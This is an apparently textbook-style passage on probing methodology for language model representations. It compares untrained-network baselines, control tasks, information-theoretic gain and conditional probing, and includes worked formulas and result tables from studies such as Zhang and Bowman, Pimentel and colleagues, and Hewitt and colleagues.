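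*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. To save memory, the paper updates the same probe at each step, mixing in some older examples, instead of retraining it on all past data. Its codelengths are therefore not directly comparable with those from full retraining.

It also sets a demanding standard, that a selective probe should fail to compress the control task, so its codelength should be about the same as the uniform code's or longer. That standard suits labels drawn independently for each example, which no probe can compress. But Voita and Titov's probes would wrongly fail it, because random tags that stay fixed for each word compress about tenfold on ELMo's first recurrent layer. When units such as words recur, it is more useful to compare the real and control codelengths,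 since a codelength below the uniform code's shows only that the probe has learned something about the labels.

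## Comparing against untrained networks and simpler representations

The partly random ELMo that Voita and Titov probed is one of several baselines that keep the real labels and change the representation. The experimenter trains one probe on the network's activations and another of the same kind on a simpler representation, such as the activations of an untrained copy or plain word vectors. If the scores are close, a probe can do about as well without the information that the simpler representation lacks.

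### What random layers preserve

A probe can succeed on an untrained network because the network's vectors, unlike noise, depend on the input sentence. The weights are drawn at random once and then fixed, so the same sentence always produces the same vectors, and different sentences almost always produce different ones.

A simplified recurrent layer shows what those vectors contain. Let $x_t$ be the vector of the word at position $t$, and let $W$ and $U$ be fixed random matrices. The layer computes $h_t = W x_t + U h_{t-1}$, which expands to

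$$h_t = W x_t + UW x_{t-1} + U^2 W x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The sum includes every earlier word, multiplied by a matrix that depends on its distance from the current word, so a probe can tell "they" in the previous position from "they" in the current one. If $U$ halves the length of every vector, the previous word contributes about half as much as the current one and the word before it a quarter, so near neighbors are the easiest to recover. In a transformer, by contrast, random attention blends in vectors from other positions, while residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry the word's own vector to higher layers.

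This is enough for a probe to tag many ambiguous words. The probe can learn from its labels that "love" is a verb after "they" and a noun after "the", so the random layer only needs to encode both words in one vector. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they keep a random recurrent network fixed and train only a classifier on its states.

Random layers can also do more than store words. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that randomly initialized Transformers with frozen inner layers could perform a range of tasks when only their input and output embeddings were trained. Some produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text. These networks were partly trained, since their embeddings were fitted to each task, but the results still suggest that an untrained network is a more demanding baseline than guessing.

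### Fewer labels separate trained from untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on how many labels the probe is trained on. They trained two-layer recurrent encoders on four tasks: language modeling, English-to-German translation, predicting neighboring sentences, and autoencoding (reproducing the input). They left other encoders untrained, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 using two random seeds.

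Zhang and Bowman's probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted the 45 Penn Treebank tags and, separately, 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it and so depend more on context. They trained it on all the labeled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%, or about 400 sentences. They also scored a tagger that gives each word its most common tag. The table shows results for the better recurrent layer of each encoder. The language model results are for the one trained on 63 million sentences, and the untrained results are for the first of the two seeds.

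| Task and share of labels | Language model | Untrained encoder | Most common tag | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags, 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 7.7 |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 23.0 |

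On part-of-speech tagging, the language model leads the untrained encoder by only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the labels, but by 20 points when it is trained on 1% of them. A probe on the untrained encoder has to learn combinations of words one by one, and few combinations recur in 400 sentences. The trained encoder gives similar vectors to words with similar roles, so its probe needs fewer examples. The online code also captures this difference because it counts the errors a probe makes early in training.

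With so few labels, the random recurrent layers made the probe do worse. On parts of speech, it scored 79.1% using only the untrained encoder's word vectors, which are also random, and 74.5% using the first recurrent layer. That layer's output mixes in neighboring words, which a probe can't use until it has seen enough examples to learn what they imply.

The amount of labeled data can even reverse a ranking. In the first recurrent layer, the untrained encoder beat every autoencoder at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the labels, but lost to every one of them when it had 1% of the labels. Either comparison alone could mislead a researcher about whether autoencoding destroys or creates grammatical information. Autoencoding seems to make some structure easier to learn while discarding details that a probe with more labels could have used.

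Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained encoders were memorizing configurations of neighboring words. To test whether the encoders made this possible, they trained probes to name the word a fixed number of positions away from a given state. The untrained encoders did better than all the trained ones. If tagging depended only on recovering the neighbors, the untrained encoders should also have been the best at tagging, but the language models were. The trained encoders must therefore contain useful information besides the identity of nearby words.

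The argument is good, though the test covered only about 1,000 words, each occurring between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus. This leaves out the most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", which are probably the most useful neighbors for tagging. A trained encoder could be worse than an untrained one at recalling rarer words and still be as good at recalling these.

Earlier researchers had found that the first recurrent layer of trained translation models was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained encoders, with 93.7% accuracy on the first layer and 90.5% on the second, so training isn't needed to explain the pattern. To find out which layers encode a property because of training, an experimenter should compare every trained layer with the same layer of an untrained encoder.

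### Choosing which weights to randomize

"Untrained" can mean several things, and the choice determines what a difference in scores shows.

| Baseline | What the trained network has in addition |
|---|---|
| All weights random, including the embeddings | Everything it learned |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above them | What it learned beyond its word vectors |
| One block of layers random | What it learned in that block |
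| An earlier training checkpoint | What it learned after that point |
| Word vectors alone | All use of context, learned or not |

Randomizing all the weights is the simplest choice, but it makes it hard to tell which part of the trained network produced the result. Trained embeddings already place "flour" near "sugar", unlike random ones, so a trained network could beat a fully random one because of its embeddings alone, even if its upper layers didn't make the property any easier to predict. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest rules out this explanation.

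*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) names these variants. "Step-0" is the network before its first training step, and "re-randomized" networks come in two versions, depending on whether the embeddings are re-randomized too. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active, but the same distinction applies to probes.

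The strength of an untrained baseline can also depend on the distribution of its random weights. Very small weights leave a recurrent layer almost linear, while large ones can push its units toward their maximum or minimum output, where they respond little to changes in the input. Orthonormal matrices, as in the random ELMo, preserve the lengths of vectors and lose no information by themselves. A paper that uses a "randomly initialized" baseline should therefore state which distribution it used.

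*What do you learn from context?* (2019) used the random ELMo before Voita and Titov did, along with two simpler baselines. One is ELMo's own spelling vector for each word, which contains no context. The other adds a convolutional layer that combines the vectors of a few adjacent words. Comparing ELMo with the spelling vectors measures how much context contributes overall, while comparing it with the convolutional baseline measures how much more distant words contribute beyond local clues, such as a nearby "the". The random ELMo tests whether the context has to pass through trained weights.

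Randomizing a single block gives later layers inputs unlike any they processed in training, so a drop in the probe's score on those layers may reflect general disruption. The result is easiest to interpret at the output of the randomized block.

### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks need a similar check, since many also return plausible findings on random networks.

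For a probe, the test has four steps:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its held-out score, $s$.
2. Create $B$ random networks of the same architecture, each with its own seed.
3. Train a new probe on each, with the same data and procedure, and record the scores $s_1, \dots, s_B$.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the real one and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B+1}.$$

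This is the formula for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of the shuffles. If $B = 100$ and no random network scores as high as the real one, then $p = 1/101$, or 0.0099. If three do, $p = 4/101$, or 0.040. With $B = 20$, the lowest possible value is $1/21$, or 0.048, so even one random network matching the real one raises $p$ above 0.05.

The number of seeds needed depends on their purpose. A handful is enough to show that a large gap is much bigger than the variation between seeds, but a formal test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19. Zhang and Bowman ran two, which could never give a p-value below $1/3$ but are still informative. With all the labels, the two scored 93.7% and 93.8% on parts of speech in the first layer, so chance differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain a gap of 3 points.

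Testing several layers requires more random networks. BERT's base version has 12 layers, and a standard correction for 12 tests (Bonferroni) lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042. No result with $B = 100$ can pass that threshold, and the researcher would need at least 239 random networks. The researcher can use fewer by letting $s$ be the best score across all layers and comparing it with the best layer's score from each random network. This requires only one test for the whole network, but it doesn't identify which layers passed.

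When a test randomizes all the weights, a random network can still pass at the 0.05 level up to 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons* paper therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it claims that no such artifacts can remain. A small $p$ also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If random networks' scores vary by a tenth of a point, a trained network that beats them by half a point will pass easily, so the difference in scores belongs next to the p-value.

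Besides random weights, the paper lists random rotations of the representation as a cheap alternative. These are no use for testing a linear probe that reads the rotated layer. If $Q$ is a rotation, a probe with weights $w$ on $h$ has an exact counterpart with weights $Qw$ on $Qh$, since

$$(Qw)^\top (Qh) = w^\top h.$$

Each linear probe on the real representation has a counterpart on the rotated one that makes the same predictions. A penalty on the squared size of the weights is also the same for both, so the two representations should give the same score. Rotation is a sensible control for claims about single neurons, because it spreads each neuron's activity over many others.

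### Control functions and gain

Word vectors are the natural baseline for a property like part of speech, which depends mostly on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) expresses the comparison with this baseline in bits. Let $T$ be a token's tag and $R$ its representation. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a tag, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed once $R$ is known.

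A control function $c$ takes the representation and throws some of it away. Pimentel and colleagues' functions keep only the identity of the word and replace it with a fixed vector for that word. In practice, the experimenter can read the word from the corpus instead of recovering it from $R$. The gain is the information that $R$ has about the tag and $c(R)$ lacks:

$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

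True gain can't be negative, because processing a representation cannot add information to it, but Pimentel and colleagues' estimates were negative for some languages when they probed a multilingual version of BERT. They used two kinds of word vector. FastText vectors come from a separate model trained on text, which also draws on spelling. "One-hot" vectors only number the words, so the probe has to learn everything else about them from its labels. All figures are in bits per token.

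| Language | $H(T)$ | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

The negative values come from imperfect probes. Nobody can measure $H(T \mid R)$ directly, so the experimenter uses a trained probe's average loss on held-out data. This exceeds the true entropy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's. If $K_R$ is that excess for the probe on $R$, and $K_c$ the excess for the probe on $c(R)$, then

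$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{estimated}} = \mathcal{G} + K_c - K_R.$$

The estimate is negative when the probe on BERT falls short of its optimum by more than the other probe does, and the true gain is too small to make up the difference. For Turkish, $K_R$ must exceed $K_c$ by at least 0.13 bits, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

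The two control functions show how large these errors can be. One-hot vectors identify every word, and for practical purposes so do fastText vectors. Both therefore contain the same information about the tag, and perfect probes would produce identical columns for them. For Turkish, the columns differ by 0.65 bits, five times the size of the negative gain. Turkish builds many forms from each stem, so many words in the test set are rare or new. A one-hot vector for a new word doesn't help a probe, whereas fastText can use the word's suffix.

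Using gain to study a network has a deeper problem. BERT's representations are almost certainly lossless, so a perfect probe could recover the whole sentence from $R$. True gain is then the information that the rest of the sentence provides about a word's tag. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, this is a property of the language, such as Turkish or English. An untrained BERT would therefore have the same true gain as a trained one, and any difference between the two must lie in what an imperfect probe can extract.

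### Giving the probe both representations

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the limits of the probe part of the definition. They build on a theory of usable information that Yilun Xu and colleagues had published the year before. The researcher chooses a family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

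$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big].$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty from knowing $R$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, computation can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, makes its topic much easier for a linear probe to predict, and a network can do the same for the tags in a sentence. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is therefore meaningful in a way that true gain is not.

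Hewitt and colleagues also change what the probe receives. Baselined probing, their term for subtracting the score of a baseline representation $R_0$ from the score of $R$, penalizes $R$ for lacking information that $R_0$ contains. Suppose 80% of tokens belong to words that are always nouns or always verbs, in equal numbers, and 20% belong to words like "love" that are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. If $R_0$ consists of word vectors, which identify only the word, it leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty per token about the part of speech. A layer that correctly marks the ambiguous tokens as nouns or verbs but carries no information about the others leaves 0.8 bits. Baselined probing gives this layer $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ bits, although it contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

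Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors, joined end to end, and subtracts the score with the second one replaced by zeros:

$$\text{score}([R_0; R]) - \text{score}([R_0; \mathbf{0}]).$$

With $R_0$ and $R$ together, no uncertainty remains in the example, so the layer gets credit for the full 0.2 bits. If the score is the negative of the average loss, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid R_0) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R_0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R_0, R).$$

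This can't be negative in theory, because the family includes probes that give $R$ zero weight, which do as well as a probe that never received $R$. An estimate can still fall below zero if the probe overfits.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare ELMo's recurrent layers, with the model's spelling vector as $R_0$. Each cell gives the first layer's value, then the second's, in bits.

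| Property | Baselined | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 coarse tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For coarse tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the lead arose because the second layer had lost some information that the spelling vector already provided. Hewitt and Liang suspected in 2019 that word identity was distorting this comparison, and conditional probing removes that distortion. In RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT, the same method showed that part-of-speech information from context persists into deep layers, where baselined probing had shown a decline.

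The conditional value minus the baselined one equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R_0, R)$, which is what the baseline adds to the layer. The true difference can't be negative, but the estimate for sentiment on the first layer is −0.01, so differences of that size in the table could be due to estimation error or rounding.

The result depends on the probe family. A linear probe adds the contributions of $R_0$ and $R$, so it can't use a signal in $R$ that means "noun" for some words and "verb" for others.

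Conditional probing still needs a comparison with an untrained network. A random nonlinear layer on top of the word vectors adds no information, but it may rearrange what is there so that a linear probe can use more of it, and conditional probing would count that as a gain over the word vectors. To measure the effect of training alone, an experimenter can set $R_0$ to the untrained network's vector at the same layer.

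### Training a network that has no use for the property

Probing an untrained network shows what a probe can find before the network has learned anything. It can't show whether training encoded a property because the property was useful. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues built control datasets, which they used for their finding about tense. In a control dataset, every example used to train the probed model has the same value for the property, so the property can't help with the task.

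Besides the past-tense dataset, they made two more from MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. In one, both sentences have a singular subject, and in the other, both have a singular object. As with tense, they compared each control encoder with one trained on an equally large random sample of MultiNLI. These are the probe's accuracies for a recurrent encoder that averages its states over the sentence, with guessing at 50%:

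| Property held constant | Training pairs | Ordinary / control data | Same, starting from random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 69,652 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Singular subject | 102,452 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Singular object | 43,178 | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

The samples need to be the same size, because otherwise an encoder trained on the control data might do worse just because it saw fewer sentences. Ravichander and colleagues also tested the encoders on inference itself. On past-tense pairs, the control encoder, which was trained only on such pairs, got 65.1% right and the encoder trained on ordinary pairs got 63.5%, so the control encoder wasn't missing anything it needed for that version of the task.

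Ordinary training gave higher probing accuracy than control training in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered three properties and four kinds of encoder. Across all 12, its accuracy was 0.8 points higher on average. Usefulness may therefore have a small effect, but it is much smaller than the 10 to 20 points that separate pretrained from random word vectors in the table. With random word vectors, the average difference between ordinary and control training was 0.3 points. The encoders with random vectors still scored well above 50%, and testing an untrained encoder with the same vectors would show how much of that accuracy required any training.

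In their artificial task, where the network compares the first letters of two strings, Ravichander and colleagues varied how the irrelevant letter "c" related to the answer. They inserted it at random, or only in first strings that began with "a", or in both strings whenever they began with "a", or whenever the answer was "yes". The probe detected it well above chance in every case. Smaller encoders, with as few as 10 units, retained less of the "c" while doing the task about as well. This fits the behavior of random recurrent layers, which mix every letter of the string into their state before any training. An encoder therefore doesn't have to learn to represent the "c", and if it has spare capacity, training puts little pressure on it to remove the letter.

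## Choosing the size of the probe

Control tasks, codelengths and untrained networks all help experimenters interpret a probe's score, but they still have to decide how large a probe to train. Hewitt and Liang recommend a probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task, which usually means a small one. A year later, Pimentel and colleagues instead recommended whichever probe predicts the property best, however complex it is.

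Hewitt and Liang reason that the more a probe can decide without relying on the linguistic properties of a representation, the less its accuracy reflects those properties. A multilayer probe that can pair thousands of words with arbitrary tags could have learned the real tags the same way. Barez and colleagues cite a more extreme case from 2025. Sutter and colleagues studied maps that match a network's activations to the steps of a simpler algorithm, and a sufficiently complex map could match even a randomly initialized network to the algorithm.

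Restricting the probe can also lead researchers to underestimate what a representation contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, describes a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### The best probe gives the tightest bound

Pimentel and colleagues define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits that a representation $R$ provides about a property $T$:

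$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

A probe's expected loss on new examples can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$. If $L$ is that loss in bits, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - L.$$

For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23, so the representations carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. Both bounds are correct, but deliberately weakening the probe makes the bound less informative. The loss has to be measured on held-out data, because a probe that has memorized its training labels can have almost no training loss whatever the vectors contain.

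Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can predict the tags of new tokens only if their vectors carry information about those tags. Even a probe that looks up the usual tag for "flour" needs a vector that identifies the word, and identifying the word provides information about its tag.

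### BERT and the sentence hold the same information

This definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues prove themselves. Let $S$ be a sentence and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the sequence of vectors that BERT computes from it. By the data processing inequality, computation can't add information about $T$, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

Now assume that every vector is unique, meaning that BERT never gives the same vector to two different sentences or to two positions in one sentence. Then an inverse function recovers the sentence from the vectors. Applying it can't add information either, so

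$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech, or any other property, as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network with unique vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues call the uniqueness assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two vectors are extremely unlikely to be exactly the same. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Counting alone isn't quite enough, however, because ELMo's spelling layer has many possible vectors but still gives every token of "love" the same one.

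*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gave better support by proving a similar property for decoder-only Transformers, the architecture of GPT-style models. For any two prompts, the proof treats the distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. A randomly initialized network therefore gives different prompts different vectors with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six trained models, no two different prompts had the same vector.

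The proof doesn't cover BERT, which isn't a decoder-only model, and its guarantee can fail for networks with quantized values or non-smooth activation functions. For GPT-style models, the result means that a word's vector holds as much information as the text up to that word, which may be less than the whole sentence holds. For example, the vector for "love" in "love is patient" can't reflect the later words that show "love" is a noun.

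If the mutual information is known in advance, measuring it with ever better probes can't reveal what a network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that searching for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical" under their own definition. Training can still change how easily a probe extracts the information, and they urge researchers to define that ease more rigorously. They warn that counting layers is inadequate, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate very complicated functions if it has enough units.

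A layer's vectors can contain all the information in a prompt without making it easy to extract, as Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering prompts shows. Given the layer's vectors at every position, the method runs the network on one candidate token after another until the result matches the observed vector, then moves on to the next position. The decoder therefore needs a copy of the network to recover the prompt.

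### Objections to the control task

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs controls, but they object to the design of control tasks. A control task gives each word type one fixed label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. "Love", for example, is always labeled a noun or always labeled a verb. Assigning the labels at random also removes the regularities of real language, and they consider the resulting task relatively trivial.

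They point out that the control task is so trivial that a lookup table with no learned parameters reaches the ceiling derived earlier for a perfect memory. This is hardly a flaw, since the task is designed to measure lookup. The table also receives the word itself, whereas a probe has to recover the word from a vector, and the control partly measures how well it does so.

The objection about ambiguity is more serious. A probe can solve the control task without using context, so control accuracy doesn't show how well the probe could memorize combinations of words. Zhang and Bowman suspected this kind of memorization in their untrained encoders. A probe could do poorly on the word-type control and still rely on memorized combinations.

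Their last objection is that selectivity penalizes memorization, although knowing a language requires a lot of it. Children, for example, have to learn words one at a time. The network has to memorize words too, but the control task concerns the probe's memory. Suppose a network has learned the grammatical gender of thousands of French nouns. If its vectors for feminine nouns share some feature, a probe trained on some nouns can predict the gender of others. If the probe succeeds only on nouns from its training set, it may have memorized their genders from the labels. Testing it on new nouns helps to distinguish these cases. French noun endings also give clues to gender, so the same test on a probe trained on spelling alone is needed for comparison.

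A network could also store each noun's gender in a way that no simple rule covers. A highly selective probe would then miss that information, so the argument made by Pimentel and colleagues has merit here. With a more flexible probe, however, the researcher would have trouble telling whether the network had stored the exceptions or the probe had memorized them.

### The same errors as evidence for both sides

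Both sides cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that the multilayer probe mistook singular proper nouns for plural ones more often than the linear probe did in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." and "Dataproducts". To Hewitt and Liang, these errors suggest that the multilayer probe combined separate signals into a category that ELMo itself may not represent.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. The more complex probe is more accurate overall, so they expect the simpler one to give misleading results more often. They argue that the way to avoid such errors is to use a better probe.

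We can't choose between the probes by overall accuracy, since they differ by only 0.1 points, and the linear probe had its own weakness with adjectives such as "rental" in "rental equipment". A probe that got both kinds of phrase right would give a tighter bound on the information, as Pimentel and colleagues want. But it wouldn't help answer Hewitt and Liang's question of whether ELMo has a category of plural proper nouns or only separate signals that a probe can combine.

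The other disputed case compares ELMo's second recurrent layer with an untrained recurrent network that receives ELMo's trained spelling vectors. Each cell gives accuracy on real tags, then selectivity.

| Representation | Linear probe | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.1 / 1.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 / 31.4 | 97.0 / 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang argue that selectivity reveals a contribution from training, even though the multilayer probe's accuracy alone suggests there was none. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that still reaches 97.0% must rely more on properties that emerged in training.

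Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe was too weak and that a more complex one would have reduced the risk of misreading the result. (They describe the baseline as ELMo's word-type layer, although it also had the untrained recurrent network on top.) But by their own theorem, perfect probes would score the same on both networks if both preserve the sentence, so a better probe should bring the scores closer together. The multilayer probe's near tie is roughly what the theorem predicts. It is a poor guide to what ELMo learned because training affects how easily information can be extracted, and a strong probe depends less on that ease.

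### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They begin by defending Hewitt and Liang's distinction. If $K$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's, the probe's loss is

$$L = H(T) - I(T;R) + K.$$

A low loss can therefore reflect a representation with a lot of information, a probe that has learned the task well (a small $K$), or both.

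This preserves only part of the distinction. $K$ can't be negative, so a poor probe can lead us to underestimate the information in the representation, but even a good one can't push the loss below what that information allows. The formula does explain why two representations with the same information can have different losses, since one may be easier for the probe to learn from.

Zhu and Rudzicz then compare control tasks with control functions, using loss instead of accuracy for both. Let $C$ be the control label, and let $L_c$ and $K_c$ be the loss and divergence of the control probe. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

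$$L_c - L = I(T;R) - I(C;R) + H(C) - H(T) + K_c - K.$$

If the control labels are independent of the representation, $I(C;R)$ is zero. The entropies $H(C)$ and $H(T)$ don't depend on the probe, so the difference equals $I(T;R)$ plus a constant, with an error of $K_c - K$. The estimated gain from a control function has an error of the same form. If that function replaces each vector with noise independent of the tag, the true gain is also $I(T;R)$. Randomizing the labels is then equivalent to randomizing the representations, apart from terms that depend only on the randomization and the label distribution. The derivation also assumes that probes with the same settings fit the real task equally well in both experiments.

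Neither of the original controls meets these conditions. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are fixed for each word, so a representation that identifies the word also determines its control tag. In that case $I(C;R) = H(C)$, and the difference becomes

$$L_c - L = K_c - K - H(T \mid R).$$

The last term is the same for every probe, so this control ranks probes by how much worse they learn the random tags than the real ones. Hewitt and Liang set out to measure the quantity that Zhu and Rudzicz treat as error. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions also fail the condition, because they keep the word's identity, which is highly informative about its tag. The proof applies to random labels drawn separately for every token, which no probe can predict on held-out text.

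Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT by both selectivity and gain. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). These correlations are very weak, but they call the agreement high because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. This suggests that the choice of criterion and the choice between accuracy and loss can each change which probe looks best.

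Their practical advice is less controversial. By either criterion, smaller probes were generally better and a little weight decay helped. With limited data, the largest probe may not perform best, so even a researcher who follows Pimentel and colleagues should try small ones.

### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to avoid choosing a probe. They recast tagging as next-token prediction by GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. The model receives a sentence followed by the word to tag, and the token it predicts next is taken as the answer. GPT-2's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the input to steer the model toward the task.

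They compared this method with ordinary linear and multilayer probes on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomized, using both real tags and word-type control tags.

| Network | Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
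| Random | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | Multilayer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The two baselines lead to conflicting conclusions about prompting. On the random network, prompting is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so the prefix seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the trained network, prompting learns arbitrary tags better than either probe and has the lowest selectivity.

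Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. Resetting the network lowered control accuracy for prompting from 74.48% to 7.66%. Prompting is an unusual case, since the prefix works through the network's own layers and may need their trained computations to memorize anything. But control accuracy also fell by 24 points for the multilayer probe and 13 for the linear probe, although their designs hadn't changed.

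Hewitt and Liang found the opposite effect. Their multilayer probe scored 95.5% on control tags with the untrained network and 88.2% with ELMo's second layer. One likely reason is that their untrained network kept ELMo's trained spelling vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomized everything. Li and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, which gives a probe less time to memorize words from unhelpful vectors.

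A researcher therefore can't look up a probe's selectivity in an earlier paper and assume it holds for a new network. This finding counts against treating control accuracy as a fixed measure of probe size. It is less of a problem for Hewitt and Liang, who compared selectivity across ELMo's layers to find out where word identity was easiest to read.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, go further and remove the correct answers from training. They fine-tune language models on arithmetic using reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. One checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 improved by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, while an earlier one improved by only 4.3 points from 2.5%. The gains were erratic, with four of the better checkpoint's eight runs producing most of its improvement and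 some nearby checkpoints getting worse on average. Because the method changes the model's weights, it measures what the model could do after further training rather than what a probe can read in a frozen layer.

### Accuracy over a range of complexities

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes training many probes and reporting the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It argues that neither goal is enough by itself. Pursuing only accuracy is ordinary work on building a better tagger, and a preference for the simplest probe favors one-hot vectors, because a very simple probe can use little besides word identity.

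A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Plotting these probes for one representation, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, gives that representation's Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, up to a fixed limit on complexity, is the Pareto hypervolume.

Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. Representation A allows 60% accuracy from complexity 0.2 and 90% from 0.5. Representation B allows 80% from complexity 0.1 but never improves. Their hypervolumes are

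$$A: 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.63, \qquad B: 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

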